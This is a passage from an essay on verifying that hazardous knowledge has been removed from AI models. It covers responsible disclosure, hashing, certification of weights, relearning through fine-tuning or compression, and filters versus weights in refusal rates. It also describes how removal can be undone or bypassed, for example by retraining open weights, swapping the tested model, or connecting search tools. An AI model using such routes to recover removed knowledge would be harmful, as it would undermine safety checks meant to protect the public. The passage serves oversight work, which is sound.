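This system works poorly for hazardous knowledge left in a model. The developer of a closed model can quickly add a filter, but removing the knowledge may require months of new training. An open-weight model may be impossible to repair, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If the knowledge has not been removed by the deadline, a detailed method for recovering it would be as dangerous as before. The developer would therefore know that a responsible researcher could never carry out the threat to publish everything.

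The researcher could publish only the model's name, the broad subject, the kind of test, and the scores of the model and its control, which would be enough to contradict a claim of removal. These facts would give an attacker little help with a closed model, which the attacker can't retrain, but an attacker with an open-weight model would learn that retraining is worth trying. Wei and colleagues took less risk in publishing on Evo 2 because the ability they recovered was too weak to be of much use.

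The researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private report to stop the developer from later disputing what it contained. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long report, but if the report comes before a court or a regulator, anyone can check that nobody has altered it.

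Someone must still receive the finding, confirm it and act on it. For software, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University relays reports between researchers and makers, and can step in when a maker doesn't respond. No equivalent seems to exist for hazardous knowledge in AI models. The developer could do all three, but it has the most to lose from confirming the finding. The British and American institutes could receive a report and, for an open-weight model, repeat the test themselves, but they apparently can't order a developer to withdraw anything. California's attorney general can take a developer to court for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but would need to use another organization's laboratory to prove it was false. A workable system would therefore need a formal agreement between an institute that can run the test and an authority that can impose a penalty,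 with a deadline for each to respond.

Whoever holds such reports will also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A small laboratory that stored a working method for restoring hazardous knowledge would be a more tempting target. Sending the method to a government institute and keeping only the scores would be safer.

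### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A certificate of removal would apply to one set of weights. For an open-weight model, the certifier could print the hash of the weights file on the certificate, and anyone could check it against the hash of their downloaded copy. A compressed version of the model would have a different hash and would need its own test, since compression can bring back knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove.

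Users of a closed model cannot compare its file with the one that was tested. The developer could give the assessor one model and run another, by mistake or on purpose. Zhou and colleagues designed a check on internal activity, but they leave proof of which model is in service outside its scope. An assessor inside the company could trace the file from the test to the servers. An outside assessor could send the same harmless questions to the tested copy and the public service and look for systematic differences, though a small change to the weights might not show.

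Developers also fine-tune models after testing, to make them write better code or follow instructions more closely, and this can accidentally restore hazardous knowledge that had only been suppressed. Any change to the weights should therefore suspend a certificate of removal until someone repeats the relearning test.

An annual audit would be too slow for a model that changes often. Suppose a developer updates its model every two weeks, making 26 versions a year, and hazardous knowledge becomes recoverable in one of them. If the next update suppresses it, an annual test on a randomly chosen version has about a 4% chance of testing the faulty one. If the fault persists in later versions, the audit will find it after six months on average, assuming the test can detect it.

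A change to the filters around a model would void a certificate about refusals, but not one about the removal of hazardous knowledge if the certifier had tested the weights directly. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous prompts refused had risen from 46% to 74%. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% within roughly a month. In both cases the blocks came mostly from systems outside the model, which suggests that the developers had adjusted their filters and not the weights. A certifier that had only asked questions through the public service would not have known whether it was certifying refusals or removal.

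Connecting a model to new tools can make even a correct certificate less useful. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, warned in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reported. A developer might remove a body of virology from the weights, then connect the model to a search engine that finds papers containing the same information in seconds. The certificate would still be accurate, but users could get the removed information through the search engine.
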